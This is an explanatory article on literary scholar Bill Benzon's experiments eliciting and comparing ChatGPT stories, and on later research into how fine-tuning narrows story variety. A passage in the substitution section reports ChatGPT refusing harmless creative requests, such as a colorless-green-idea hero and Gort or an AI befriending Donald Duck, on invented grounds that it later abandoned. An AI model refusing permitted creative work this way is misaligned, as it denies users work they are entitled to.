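# Bill Benzon's Experiments with ChatGPT Stories

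## Who is Bill Benzon, and why did he study ChatGPT through its stories?

Bill Benzon is a literary scholar who in 2023 used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, released in November 2022, to produce several hundred short stories. He wanted to learn from the stories how ChatGPT is organised internally. In some sessions he gave it a tale about a princess and a dragon and asked it to retell the tale with a different hero or villain, then noted what else changed. In others he typed only the word "story". From results like these he argued that ChatGPT organises a plot at a level above the single word, even though it writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time.

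Anyone with an account could have run these experiments. The claim Benzon drew from them is harder to check, because it concerns ChatGPT's internal workings and he could see only its output. A poem first gave him confidence, long before ChatGPT existed, that texts can reveal something about the process behind them.

### From "Kubla Khan" to ChatGPT

In the spring of 1969, his last semester as an undergraduate at Johns Hopkins University, Benzon wrote a paper on "Kubla Khan", Samuel Taylor Coleridge's 54-line poem about an emperor's pleasure-dome. Critics had often dismissed the poem as word music because it has no narrative. Benzon kept going back to it and found that each of its two parts has sections nested inside sections. To him this looked like the trace of a computation with nested loops, in which a program repeats one set of steps inside another. According to *Xanadu, GPT, and Beyond*,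 his account of his intellectual history, that idea led him to computational linguistics. In graduate school he worked on cognitive networks, which represent knowledge as concepts joined by labelled links, and he later moved on to neuroscience and cultural evolution. He felt ready for GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT's model, when OpenAI released it in 2020.

Benzon still uses the poem as a standard for AI. In *Inching “Kubla Khan” and GPT into the same intellectual framework*, he grants that the test scores researchers report for AI systems have some value, though not as measures of human thought. He asks for a device "adequate to 'Kubla Khan'", but admits that it is a serious problem to say what that would mean or how anyone would demonstrate it.

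Much of this work appeared on his blog, New Savanna, among posts on his other interests. The archive page that opens with *Kimono Mom philosophy @ 3QD* (2023) includes a session of ChatGPT stories about a hero called Jack and a magic pumpkin, along with photographs of Hoboken, six versions of "Unchain My Heart" and an essay on a Japanese cooking channel. In *Hallucinations*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Victor Mair (2023) called Benzon "our most prolific humanistic commentator about GPTs". Mair also printed Benzon's complaint that very clever people were building engines that produce language in bulk while knowing little about language or the sciences that study it. This complaint helps explain why he thought a student of literature might notice things that engineers had missed. *An Annotated Reading of ‘The Singer of Tales’ in the LLM Era* (2025) takes up his question of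 whether a language model resembles the traditional oral poet, the singer of tales.

Benzon had no plan when he first tried ChatGPT on 1 December 2022. His work on its stories began when a friend, Rich, sent him one it had written about a hero. In *Stories by ChatGPT* (2023), Benzon recalls that the story's episodes were arranged symmetrically around a central one, a form literary scholars call ring-composition, which had long interested him. He did not follow this up systematically. But he had spent years studying how stories are put together, and ChatGPT could generate as many as he wanted.

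### How a language model writes a story

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. This is next-token prediction. After "Once upon a", nearly all of the probability falls on "time"; after "The dragon", it spreads over a great many verbs. The program picks a token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. For a story of n tokens, t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole is a product of these steps:

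P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given", so each token depends on all the text before it, including the user's prompt and the earlier turns of the conversation. A detail in the first paragraph can therefore affect the last. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can give a different story on the next attempt. "Plausibility machine", a phrase from an article in the magazine ACM Queue, is a fair description of the procedure. The formula has no term for a plot, but it doesn't rule one out, because it leaves open how the model arrives at each probability.

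The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output (Benzon often calls them parameters). During training, a program takes a passage of text, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that really came next more probable. After this has been repeated over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, the weights hold whatever regularities helped with prediction. Benzon used a figure of 175 billion weights, the published size of GPT-3. In a comment on *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk* (2023), a Language Log post, he pointed out that the model goes through every weight for each token it generates, and asked how it then keeps a story on track. By then, in mid-March 2023, he had collected more than 300 stories.

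A model with only this training is a base model. It continues text, and will follow a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. To get an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers add fine-tuning, which is further training, partly on human ratings of the model's replies. This matters when reading the stories as evidence, because a habit in them could have come from either stage. Under Benzon's post *ChatGPT tells stories about XP-708-DQ, Eliezer, dragons*, one reader commented that ChatGPT tends towards a particular style of fairy tale or children's parable, and that getting fiction from a base model takes much less coaxing. Benzon assumed that fine-tuning had some effect on his stories, but he couldn't measure it with ChatGPT alone.

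### A method from the study of myth

Rich's story and one that Benzon had elicited himself differed in several surface details, and Benzon thought a single underlying difference might explain them all. This reminded him of the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss. In *Mythologiques*, his four-volume study of the myths of the Americas, Lévi-Strauss analysed one myth and then introduced a very similar one that differed systematically from it. He called the difference a transformation, a term he borrowed from group theory, a branch of algebra, and continued this way through hundreds of myths.

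*The Raw and the Cooked*, the first volume, compares a myth of the Bororo people of Brazil with myths of neighbouring peoples. In the Bororo myth, a boy is stranded on a cliff while hunting for macaws' nests, and after he returns, a storm puts out the village's fires. In the neighbouring myths, a boy is stranded in much the same way, but a jaguar rescues him and he brings fire to his people. Lévi-Strauss treated the Bororo myth as an inversion of the others, with water in place of fire, and looked for other details that were also reversed. Elements that change together are presumably connected, whether or not any storyteller could state the rule.

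Benzon compared stories, as Lévi-Strauss had, but he could have ChatGPT write the second one. In his substitution experiments, he gave ChatGPT an existing story, asked it to retell the story with one change he specified, and recorded everything else that changed. For instance, when Benzon replaced a princess known for her singing with a hero called Henry the Eloquent, the hero calmed the dragon by talking to it. In *ChatGPT: Tantalizing afterthoughts in search of story trajectories* (2023), Benzon described this as "a more active procedure" than Lévi-Strauss's.

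Benzon's method is also better controlled than Lévi-Strauss's. Lévi-Strauss depended on myths that others had written down, and a sceptic could wonder whether he had picked the pairs that suited him. Benzon chose the original story and the alteration before he saw the result. But his method has a weakness that Lévi-Strauss's didn't. The Bororo and their neighbours told their myths separately, whereas ChatGPT has the original story in its prompt while it produces the new one. What stays the same between the two versions may therefore be copying. The changes nobody asked for provide most of the information, though some of those will be due to chance.

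### Story grammars

Benzon needed a way to divide stories into parts so that he could compare two of them part by part. At first he used an old idea, the story grammar, which is a set of explicit rules for which parts a story has and in what order. The folklorist Vladimir Propp did something similar in 1928, when he broke Russian wonder tales down into 31 actions, such as the villain's misdeed and the hero's departure. These actions come in a fixed order, though a tale need not have them all. In the 1970s psychologists and AI researchers wrote such rules the way a linguist writes rules for sentences. David Rumelhart's 1975 grammar starts with "Story → Setting + Episode" and then splits an episode into an event and a reaction to it.

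This suited the symbolic AI of the 1970s and 1980s, in which programmers gave a computer its knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. If such a program produced a story with a beginning, a middle and an end, someone had written that requirement into it.

Benzon's own version, in *A note about story grammars in ChatGPT* (2023), used the vocabulary of that period. A story is a frame with slots, and either a piece of text or another frame can fill each slot. His hero stories had five, which he named as follows:

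- Donné, a literary critic's term for what is given at the start: the opening situation
- Disturb, an event that upsets it
- Plan, a response to the disturbance
- Enact, the carrying out of the plan
- Celebrate, the happy aftermath

He kept these five story segments, but within weeks he replaced the term "grammar" with "story trajectory", since nobody had written any such rules into ChatGPT.

### Why start from the text?

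Benzon had no access to ChatGPT's weights and doubted that they would have helped him much. In *A note about story grammars in ChatGPT*, he imagines a word processor with a broken spell checker. Someone fixing it would probably start with the spell-checking routine in the source code, and turn to the assembly code, the long list of elementary instructions that the processor carries out, only if necessary. The assembly code contains the spell checker, but nothing at that level identifies it as one. Benzon suspected that the weights similarly contain whatever holds a plot together, but that someone could study them for a long time without recognising a plot.

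He had just come across a similar comparison in a memo by Chris Olah of the AI company Anthropic. Olah works on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internals, which he likened to reverse engineering a compiled program. In his analogy, the weights are the program and the network's architecture is the unusual machine that runs it. Neel Nanda, another researcher in the field, started from the same analogy when asked on the podcast AXRP (2023) what mechanistic interpretability is.

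The analogy is weak, however, at the middle level, which is the one Benzon wants to study. A programmer writes a spell checker's source code, but nobody wrote any for ChatGPT, so Benzon had to reconstruct the middle level from the output. This is rather like working out a spell checker's code from the words it underlines. A patient observer could learn a good deal that way, but two quite different programs might underline the same words. Benzon soon saw part of the problem himself. He wrote in *Tantalizing afterthoughts* that people design each layer of ordinary software, while in ChatGPT's case "the neural net is all there is".

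By October he had a different comparison, which does not need source code. In *ChatGPT tells 20 versions of its prototypical story* (2023), he borrows it from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Someone finds an unfamiliar device in an antique shop, with a metal ring, a lever and an X-shaped blade. An expert in mechanisms could describe how each part moves and what force it takes, and still not know what the device is. Learning that it is an olive-pitter explains the parts, because the ring holds the olive and the blade pushes out the stone. Benzon argues that researchers who take a language model apart are in the expert's position. He says they need to know what the parts accomplish, and since no engineer designed the finished model, the best place to find out is the text it produces.

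Pinker adds that the device explains the X-shaped cut at one end of a canned olive. This detail is the most useful part of the comparison for Benzon, and it also shows the limits of his method. Someone with only the olives could make a good guess at the shape of the blade, but could not tell whether a lever or a spring had driven it.

Benzon thought that studying ChatGPT's stories and studying its internals were "necessary and complementary". His January note ends by asking interpretability researchers to find his story structures in the weights and to find out what in a network could produce such structures. *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering* (2023) divides the work into three levels: the stories at the surface, the network's machinery at the bottom, and between them a hierarchy of probabilities that Benzon conjectured for the story, its segments and their sentences.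 His experiments observe only the surface, and he wrote that for the most part he made no attempt to analyse how ChatGPT achieves coherence. He thought language models offer an opportunity that human authors do not, because a researcher can request hundreds of slightly different stories and, given access, look inside the model that wrote them.

### The papers in order

Benzon published all of this as working papers and blog posts, some of which he revised over the year.

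- 15 January 2023: *A note about story grammars in ChatGPT*, with the five segments and four substitution experiments.
- 23 January: *ChatGPT intimates a tantalizing future*, in which he argues that the model is organised on more than one level. A second version followed on 28 January.
- Early February: *Tantalizing afterthoughts*, where "story trajectory" replaces "story grammar".
- 3 March: *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering*, the fullest account of the substitution experiments, with twelve of them. The third version dates from 27 August.
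- 10 April: *Stories by ChatGPT*, a collection of his posts from January and February, with a list of a dozen results that had surprised him.
- October: *ChatGPT tells 20 versions of its prototypical story*, based on twenty stories that he generated on the morning of 13 October.

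## What changes when one character in a story is replaced?

In mid-December 2022 Benzon typed "Tell me a story about a hero", and ChatGPT gave him a tale about a brave boy called Timmy. He asked for another and got five paragraphs about a princess called Aurora. Every story in his substitution experiments either revises the Aurora story directly or descends from it through another revision. Its paragraphs match his five story segments:

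- Donné: Aurora is a kind young princess in a land far away, with golden hair, blue eyes and a beautiful singing voice.
- Disturb: A dragon terrorises the kingdom, and none of the knights or soldiers can defeat it.
- Plan: Aurora is not afraid. She sets out to find the dragon and travels for days through cold and snow to its lair.
- Enact: She sings to the dragon until it is completely calm.
- Celebrate: She returns a hero and lives happily ever after.

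"Plan" is a loose name, since most of that paragraph describes a journey, and Benzon's tables label it "Plan/Transit". The singing voice seems decorative in the opening paragraph, but it saves the kingdom three paragraphs later.

For each experiment Benzon set the old and new versions side by side, one row per segment, and highlighted the words that differed.

### The twelve experiments

The twelve experiments come from *ChatGPT tells stories, and a note about reverse engineering*. A year later, in *Pattern, Conceptual Ontology, and the Well-Turned Story [ChatGPT]* (2024), Benzon called that earlier paper his most important working paper on ChatGPT. He replaced Aurora in eight of the experiments. In the other four, he started from a story in which William the Lazy had already replaced Aurora, and changed the enemy.

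| No. | Benzon replaced | Hero of the new story | Enemy in the new story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the hero | Prince Harry | dragon |
| 2 | the hero | Henry the Eloquent | dragon |
| 3 | the hero | William the Lazy | dragon |
| 4 | the hero | William the Fierce | dragon |
| 5 | the hero | XP-708-DQ | wicked witch |
| 6 | the hero | XP-708-DQ, second version | alien race |
| 7 | the hero | giant chocolate milkshake | erupting volcano |
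| 8 | the hero | colorless green idea | none: ChatGPT refused |
| 9 | the enemy | William the Lazy | witch |
| 10 | the enemy | William the Lazy | XP-708-DQ |
| 11 | the enemy | William the Lazy | clowns who kill by laughter |
| 12 | the enemy | William the Lazy | calypso-dancing space aliens |

In experiments 5, 6 and 7 Benzon asked only for a new hero, and ChatGPT replaced the dragon as well.

### Prince Harry and XP-708-DQ

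Prince Harry is about the mildest substitution in the series, and the second version of XP-708-DQ is one of the most drastic. For Harry, Benzon asked for "the same story" and told ChatGPT to make any other changes it wished. For XP-708-DQ, he asked for "a similar story" and gave no hint of who or what XP-708-DQ was.

| Segment | Prince Harry | XP-708-DQ, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Donné | Dark hair and green eyes; skill with a sword in place of the singing voice | A robot in a distant galaxy, heavily armed but kind and gentle |
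| Disturb | Identical to Aurora's, word for word | Aliens threaten the galaxy; spaceships and armies cannot defeat them |
| Plan | Only the name and pronouns differ | A journey of light years, past asteroid fields and black holes, to the alien base |
| Enact | Harry draws his sword and wins a long battle | The robot talks to the aliens and negotiates a peace treaty |
| Celebrate | Almost identical, but the dragon is "defeated" instead of "no longer a threat" | The robot returns a hero and continues its mission |

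The changes to Harry's story are connected. ChatGPT replaced singing with swordsmanship in both places, though Benzon hadn't asked for a sword. A dragon that has lost a fight is "defeated", which explains the new phrase in Celebrate. These changes are simple and obvious, as Benzon thought.

In the XP-708-DQ story, every segment changes. ChatGPT treated the name as a robot's, used the phrase "a galaxy far, far away" from *Star Wars*, and adapted the enemy, the defenders and the journey to the new setting. But a good deal of the original wording remains. "The people lived in fear, not knowing what to do" appears in both versions. The sentence before it has the same structure, but aliens replace the dragon, and spaceships and armies replace the knights and soldiers. In the Enact segment of both stories, the hero approaches the enemy and gradually calms it by voice.

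The robot's story is a little less well made than Aurora's. Its opening lists weapons and sensors, which the robot never uses, but not the "advanced language abilities" that win over the aliens. The story first mentions those abilities when the plot needs them.

### How the hero's nature shapes the plot

Benzon had noticed early on that ChatGPT seemed to treat a character as having an essence that determined its behaviour. According to *Stories by ChatGPT*, he tested this by giving new heroes descriptive epithets. One of them, Henry the Eloquent, calmed the dragon by talking to it.

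William the Lazy is a better test, because a lazy man has no obvious way to deal with a dragon. ChatGPT had his knights confront it while William gave "guidance and support from the safety of his castle". In the Disturb segment, which ChatGPT left unchanged, no knight could defeat the dragon, so the knights' success has to depend on William's advice. Benzon was surprised that ChatGPT had added elements with no counterpart in the source story, which it could not have done simply by replacing one skill with another.

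When the hero is a giant chocolate milkshake, the other characters change to suit it. In a version that Benzon posted on 25 January 2023, on the blog page that opens with *Kimono Mom philosophy @ 3QD*, the enemy is a heatwave that melts all the desserts, and ice cream and cakes replace the knights and soldiers. In experiment 7, the enemy is an erupting volcano. When Benzon tried again on 1 February, he got a monster that ruins everyone's mood. The milkshake, known for its irresistible taste, pours syrup until the monster calms down.

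Benzon used the term "story coherence" for what holds these changes together. In these stories, it mostly means that heroes act according to their nature. He admitted that the term needed an explanation he couldn't give.

Benzon concluded that the new character's nature drives its actions, even when the prompt doesn't ask for this, and that the less the new character resembles the old one, the more of the story changes. He pictured a story as a scheme with slots for its world, its characters and their actions. Replacing Aurora with Harry means refilling a few slots, while replacing her with a robot or a milkshake means refilling many. The Disturb segment fits this picture, since ChatGPT left it unchanged in experiments 1 to 4, where the new hero is human, and rewrote it for the robot and the milkshake.

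The stories support the first conclusion well. Harry, Henry, William and the milkshake each deal with the enemy in a way that suits them, though ChatGPT had to rework the plot to make this possible for William. The second conclusion is much less certain.

### The colorless green idea

Benzon also wanted to find a hero that ChatGPT would not accept, so on 17 January 2023 he asked for the Aurora story with a colorless green idea as its hero. The phrase comes from "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which the linguist Noam Chomsky made up to show that a sentence can be grammatical and still mean nothing. ChatGPT declined on the grounds that such an idea has no physical properties or characteristics that a story could use.

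In an earlier session, Benzon had asked ChatGPT whether some lines by the poet John Hollander containing the same phrase made sense, and it said they did. Benzon suggested that ChatGPT recognised stories and poems as different "realms of being", each with its own idea of what is acceptable. Two replies are weak evidence for this, particularly because he asked for an opinion on existing lines in one case and a new plot in the other.

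On 12 February Benzon tried again, and ChatGPT told him stories about colorless green ideas, including a "real" one, without magic or science fiction, about Chomsky's work. In a comment on *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*, he later posted a full retelling of the Aurora story from 17 February. In it, the colorless green idea has no physical form but is famous for sparking creativity. When a darkness falls on the land that intellectuals and scientists can't stop, the idea inspires the darkness until it recedes, where Aurora had used singing. The retelling refutes the reason ChatGPT gave for refusing in January.

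It is unclear why the answer changed. An update by OpenAI may be responsible. The retelling of 17 February came from a version of ChatGPT dated 13 February, but Benzon had not been recording versions in January. The original refusal could have come from fine-tuning, which trains an assistant in what to decline as well as how to answer, or from chance.

Other refusals were also unreliable guides to what a story can contain. After many episodes about a girl called Lily in a fairy-tale world, Benzon tried to have a flying saucer land there with Gort, the robot from the film *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. ChatGPT objected that Lily's story had not previously included science fiction, though it had earlier put a robot in a kingdom with a witch unprompted. It also said that an AI character could not make friends with Donald Duck because they belonged to different realms of fiction, but after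 Benzon argued, it made them friends in a video game.

### Wording, chance and resemblance

Benzon's prompts differed between retellings. He asked for "the same story" about Harry but "a similar story" about XP-708-DQ, which seems to allow more changes. For William the Lazy, he told ChatGPT to keep to the basic story but make other changes if it thought them necessary. Some of the difference between the mild and drastic retellings could therefore come from his instructions.

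Benzon also replaced the character in two stories outside the twelve. In one, posted in March 2023, he asked for "the same story" about Z80-Ω-D23, again without saying what that was. ChatGPT made it a machine in "a far-off land of circuits and codes", where it defeats a virus by running its anti-virus programming. In the other, he asked for "a similar story" about someone called Eliezer. ChatGPT made Eliezer a quick-witted young man who calms a giant monster by talking to it, and kept the kingdom, the knights and the journey.

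The wording "the same story" led to a small change for Harry and a large one for Z80-Ω-D23, while "a similar story" led to a small change for Eliezer and a large one for XP-708-DQ. The character seems to have mattered more than the wording. The wording may still have had some effect, since Eliezer's dragon became a monster and Harry's didn't change. But there is only one story for each combination, and Benzon's repetitions show that relying on a single story is risky.

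Benzon used the same prompt for both XP-708-DQ experiments. Experiment 5 produced a fairy tale with a robot in it: the robot lives in a kingdom with knights and soldiers, crosses mountains and dark forests, and beats a witch in battle. In experiment 6, several days later, ChatGPT wrote a story that is science fiction throughout, set in a galaxy and ending with a peace treaty. The difference could be due to chance. Benzon ran experiment 6 at the start of a new session, so earlier conversation may also have influenced experiment 5.

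Benzon could have set a baseline by replacing Aurora with another princess who sings, many times over, and counting how many words changed when the substitution hardly mattered. He could then have run each of his other prompts equally often and checked whether more words changed. Without this comparison, nobody can tell how much of the difference between Harry's story and the robot's would recur if the prompts were run again.

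In his Language Log comments, Benzon wrote that the changes depend, "it seems", on the "semantic distance" between the old character and the new one, but he had no measure of that distance and judged it by eye. This risks circularity, because the new character looks more distant from the old one when the story has changed a great deal. Most people would probably say that a milkshake is less like a princess than a talking robot is. Yet the milkshake story of 1 February still has a kingdom, a monster in a lair and a hero who charms it, while the robot in experiment 6 ends up in another galaxy.

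To test this, people who had not seen the stories could rate how much each new character resembles Aurora, and a program could count the changed words in each segment. The working paper has a section on whether a quantitative model is possible, but its evidence consists of the twelve comparisons and Benzon's comments on them.

### Copying from the prompt

The most serious difficulty is that ChatGPT may have been copying. The source story was in its prompt, so it could have produced the five segments in order without having learned how stories are organised, by following the source sentence by sentence and changing the words that no longer fitted.

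Benzon himself proposed a mechanism for this in February 2023. A team of 26 researchers at Anthropic had described induction heads, circuits in a language model that continue a pattern found earlier in the text. They are built from attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The simplest kind works like this:

1. One attention head marks each token with information about the token before it.
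2. When the model reaches some token A, another head searches the earlier text for a token that came straight after A.
3. It finds B there, and raises the probability that B will come next again.

Suppose ChatGPT has just written "The people lived in". In the source story, "fear" follows those words, so an induction head would make "fear" more probable. This would be enough to produce Harry's Disturb segment, which is a plain copy. The Anthropic team argued that induction heads can also complete patterns that match only approximately. Benzon thought they could handle his experiments, since the task is "copying with a difference", in which ChatGPT exchanges one element and then completes the pattern to suit.

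This explains much without assuming that ChatGPT plans the plot. ChatGPT may already have described Harry as a swordsman when it reaches the point where, in the source story, Aurora "approached the dragon and began to sing". The source then supplies the approach, and the earlier mention of swords makes a sword more probable than a song. Aliens and spaceships could follow from "galaxy" in much the same way. This account is only a possibility, and nobody checked it inside ChatGPT. The team gave its most precise demonstration in small models with two layers.

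One of Benzon's failed experiments fits the copying account well. He rewrote the Aurora story so that she faced an "unaligned robot", and asked for a similar story about Eliezer. ChatGPT left out the robot and wrote about a dragon. He pasted the story in again and got a dark sorceress. ChatGPT kept the robot only when he also mentioned it in the instruction above the story. Benzon wondered whether ChatGPT was losing track of who the enemy was or mixing in material from earlier in the session. The second explanation seems more likely, because the sorceress casts a spell on the kingdom, "causing chaos and destruction wherever she went", and the witch in the first XP-708-DQ story did the same, in the same words. It may be a stock phrase, but ChatGPT seems to have been copying from the wrong story.

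A retelling from 30 January is harder to explain as copying. ChatGPT had told a story in which a young man called Jack finds a magical sword in a cave and uses it to kill a dragon. Benzon asked for the story again with a magic pumpkin in the cave. In the new version, Jack first kills the dragon with an ordinary sword, and the grateful villagers then give him a map to the cave where the pumpkin is. Benzon noted that this compresses the first four segments into one paragraph and then starts a new adventure. If ChatGPT had copied the story and changed one word, Jack would have fought the dragon with the pumpkin. The order of events in the original doesn't explain why the pumpkin became a reward instead of a weapon.

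Benzon got the Aurora story by asking ChatGPT only for a story about a hero. The model produced the princess, the dragon and all five segments in order. When he made the same request on 30 January, it wrote the story of Jack and the sword in four paragraphs, with Plan and Enact sharing one. He gave it no plot to copy in either case, so the plots must have come from its training.

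## What does ChatGPT write when the prompt is only the word "story"?

Benzon also used prompts that didn't even ask for a hero, to see which stories ChatGPT would produce by default.

### Jack and the beanstalk

By his own estimate, Benzon had typed "Tell me a story" 30 to 100 times by mid-March 2023. ChatGPT kept responding with versions of "Jack and the Beanstalk". In the exchange with Victor Mair that opens *This is the 4th time I've gotten Jack and his beanstalk*, Benzon said the wording and incidents varied, but there was always a beanstalk, a giant and a hero called Jack. He gave no count of the Jack stories, so their share of the responses is unclear. He also mentioned often getting dragons, possibly from other prompts.

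The versions he posted differ a good deal. In one, Jack is a boy who trades the family's cow for magic beans. In another, he is a farmer with a wife and two children, and he steals a golden harp. In a third, he is a woodcutter who finds the beanstalk in the forest and takes it home to show his wife. ChatGPT kept the stock elements of the tale and rearranged the rest, sometimes in ways that made little sense, so it was evidently not reproducing a memorised text.

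Only "Tell me a story" led to the beanstalk story. "Tell me a story about a hero" produced other fairy tales, and "Tell me a realistic story" produced stories whose events could physically happen. ChatGPT also repeated itself when the prompt was "Tell me a true story". For a while it favoured stories about Sully Sullenberger, the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River, and Malala Yousafzai, the Pakistani education activist.

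Benzon was particularly puzzled by the happy endings. He had 100 to 200 stories from the first two prompts and none of them was sad, though ChatGPT would write a sad story if he asked for one. One commenter, Chas Belov, had a story about a woman who talks all night with a visitor, and asked ChatGPT to retell it as a Shakespearean tragedy. The worst that happens in the new version is that the man leaves in the morning and the woman is heartbroken.

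Another commenter, Chester Draws, thought it was simply that people write fairy tales with happy endings, so a model that learns from those tales will do the same. This probably explains why Jack lives happily ever after, but not why a request for any story at all produces a fairy tale.

### Twenty stories from one word

On 13 October 2023, Benzon reduced the prompt to the single word "story", using the 25 September version of ChatGPT. He generated ten stories in one session, then ten more, each in a new session. He expected more variety among the first ten, because earlier stories in a session can influence later ones.

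Nineteen of the twenty stories take place in a fairy-tale world with magic or supernatural events. Someone goes out to explore, learns something and returns to enrich the place they came from. The exception is the sixth story of the first set, in which a girl called Lily meets an artist in an urban garden. They make chalk drawings all over the place and teach others to do the same.

Even the exception is fairly close to the pattern, since Lily also ventures out, learns something and passes it on, though her story has no magic. The pattern is broad enough that the Aurora story would nearly fit it too. Benzon described the pattern after reading the stories and sorted them himself, so a stricter definition might have given a lower count.

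His evidence about variety was the heroine's name. "Elara" appears twice in the first ten stories and five times in the second ten, which is the direction he expected. Fisher's exact test shows how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty stories make up the first group. If seven of the twenty heroines are called Elara, 286 of these choices put no Elaras in the first group, 5,005 put one there and 27,027 put two. Doubling the total, to allow for equally large gaps in the other direction, gives:

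p = 2 × (286 + 5,005 + 27,027) / 184,756 ≈ 0.35

A gap of this size would turn up about a third of the time even if the sessions made no difference. If the true rates were 20% and 50%, Benzon would have needed about 45 stories in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. He called his check quick and dirty and said it needed further analysis.

His expectation may still have been right. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), Springer, Advani and colleagues got more varied stories from language models by having them write several in a shared context. But they also told the models to vary the stories, which Benzon didn't do.

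The main result is much firmer. If the twenty stories were independent, 19 out of 20 fitting the pattern would give a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 75% to nearly 100%. But the first ten came from one session, so they weren't independent. The ten separate sessions, which all fit the pattern, give an interval of about 69% to 100%, so that version of ChatGPT clearly had a strong default.

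### What makes a story "prototypical"?

Benzon called this default response ChatGPT's prototypical story. In psychology, the prototype of a category is its most typical member. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. Benzon reasoned that the word "story" places no restrictions on ChatGPT, so its response must be an abstraction over all the stories in its training data. He assumed this for lack of further information, and granted that fine-tuning had probably had some effect.

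Benzon's twenty stories support well the claim that ChatGPT had a default story. The claim that this default summarises the stories people tell has a problem, even before considering fine-tuning. A model that has only learned to predict text should produce random samples rather than a summary, so twenty of its stories should look like twenty stories from the training data, with a similar mixture of crime, romance, war and ghosts.

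A defender of Benzon's explanation could say that the prompt favors bedtime stories. On the web, the words "tell me a story" may well come before bedtime stories more often than before thrillers, and a one-word request to a chatbot may have a similar effect. This is plausible, but the default would then be an abstraction over bedtime stories rather than stories in general.

The main rival explanation is that fine-tuning narrowed a wider range of stories down to one kind.

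### Why 19 out of 20 cannot identify the cause

When developers fine-tune a model on human ratings, they usually reward it for replies that people would rate highly and penalise it for moving too far from the base model. Suppose the base model gives a story y the probability P_base(y), the story's reward is r(y), and β is the strength of the penalty. The tuned model that strikes the best balance is then:

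P_tuned(y) ∝ P_base(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A small β lets the reward change the probabilities a great deal.

Human raters tend to prefer the familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that they favour replies to which base models already give a high probability, even among replies that are equally correct. If this preference adds α × log P_base(y) to the reward, and the stories are otherwise equally good, the formula becomes:

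P_tuned(y) ∝ P_base(y)^(1 + α/β)

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 7.

This illustration uses invented numbers and treats each type of plot as a single outcome. Suppose 60% of a base model's stories are about someone who explores and brings a benefit home. The odds of that plot against all others are 1.5 to 1. Raising them to the seventh power gives about 17 to 1, or a 94% share. The favoured plot can also reach about 94% without starting in the majority, for example if it starts with a 20% share and eight other plots have 10% each.

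Benzon would probably have seen about 19 explorers out of 20 in either case, and the result would have been just as likely if the base model's share was already 95% and fine-tuning changed nothing. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a related effect. When groups of raters disagree, a tuned model can produce the majority's choice at a rate far above the majority's share of the raters.

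### Base models and tuned models

Separating the two explanations requires giving the same task to a base model and to the tuned model made from it. Springer and colleagues did this with eight pairs of models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model labelled every story for eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location, the genre and the narrative structure, and the researchers measured how much the labels varied.

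The tuned models' stories varied much less than the base models'. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger tuned models wrote less varied ones. When the team fine-tuned its own models, using more examples also reduced variety.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can narrow a model's stories. It is weaker evidence about why ChatGPT writes fairy tales, because "Once upon a time" had already steered every model towards one. The measure also averages over all eight attributes, so it doesn't isolate plot.

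*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) followed one model, OLMo 32B, through four stages: the base model, training on example replies, training on preferences between replies, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At each stage, the model continued stories by human authors from several sources, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*. The base model's continuations of the *New Yorker* stories varied in style about six times as much as the original endings. After training on example replies, the continuations varied 0.84 times as much as the originals, and after the final stage, about half as much.

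The emotions changed too. A classifier found conflict in about 47% of the base model's sentences, compared with 20% in the human endings and 7.5% in the final model's. These changes may help explain why ChatGPT's stories are so gentle. They explain less about why none of Benzon's were sad, because sadness and loss stayed comparatively stable after the first stage of tuning. Some of the change at that first stage may come from the prompt, since the tuned models received an instruction and the base model received only the story.

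Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models can start out too uniform or too varied, and that training on examples can correct either problem. However, it describes preference training as reducing variety. ChatGPT had both kinds of training.

### Where does Elara come from?

Elara was the heroine in seven of Benzon's twenty stories, and her name offers another test of his explanation. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four recent models, using "Tell me a story" and four similar prompts. Elara appeared in 13.1% of them. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, among them "Elias", "keeper" and "clockmaker".

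One of the four models was a smaller OLMo, whose training data is public, so Hamilton and Mimno could look for the source of these words. They found the following rates for "Elara", per million words:

| Text | Occurrences of "Elara" |
|---|---|
| Contemporary published novels | 0.0 |
| Fiction from the web in OLMo's original training data | 1.2 |
| Fiction in OLMo's fine-tuning data | 108 |
| Stories written by the four models | 1,221 |

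Even in the fine-tuning data, only 3,053 of 78,958 stories contained any of the eleven words. The share rose with each stage, from 3.0% of the stories used as example replies to 8.0% of those in the preference data and 10.9% of those in the reinforcement learning data.

OLMo and ChatGPT were trained on different data, but it would be surprising if Elara were a common heroine in one training set and almost absent from the other. If ChatGPT's stories were an abstraction over all stories, a third of their heroines should not have such a rare name. Benzon could reply that his claim was about the plot, and that the name could have come from elsewhere. Hamilton and Mimno counted words, not plots, so their results don't settle this. They suspect that fine-tuning steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content in many of the training stories, leaving the lighthouse keepers as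 a safe choice, but they didn't test this.

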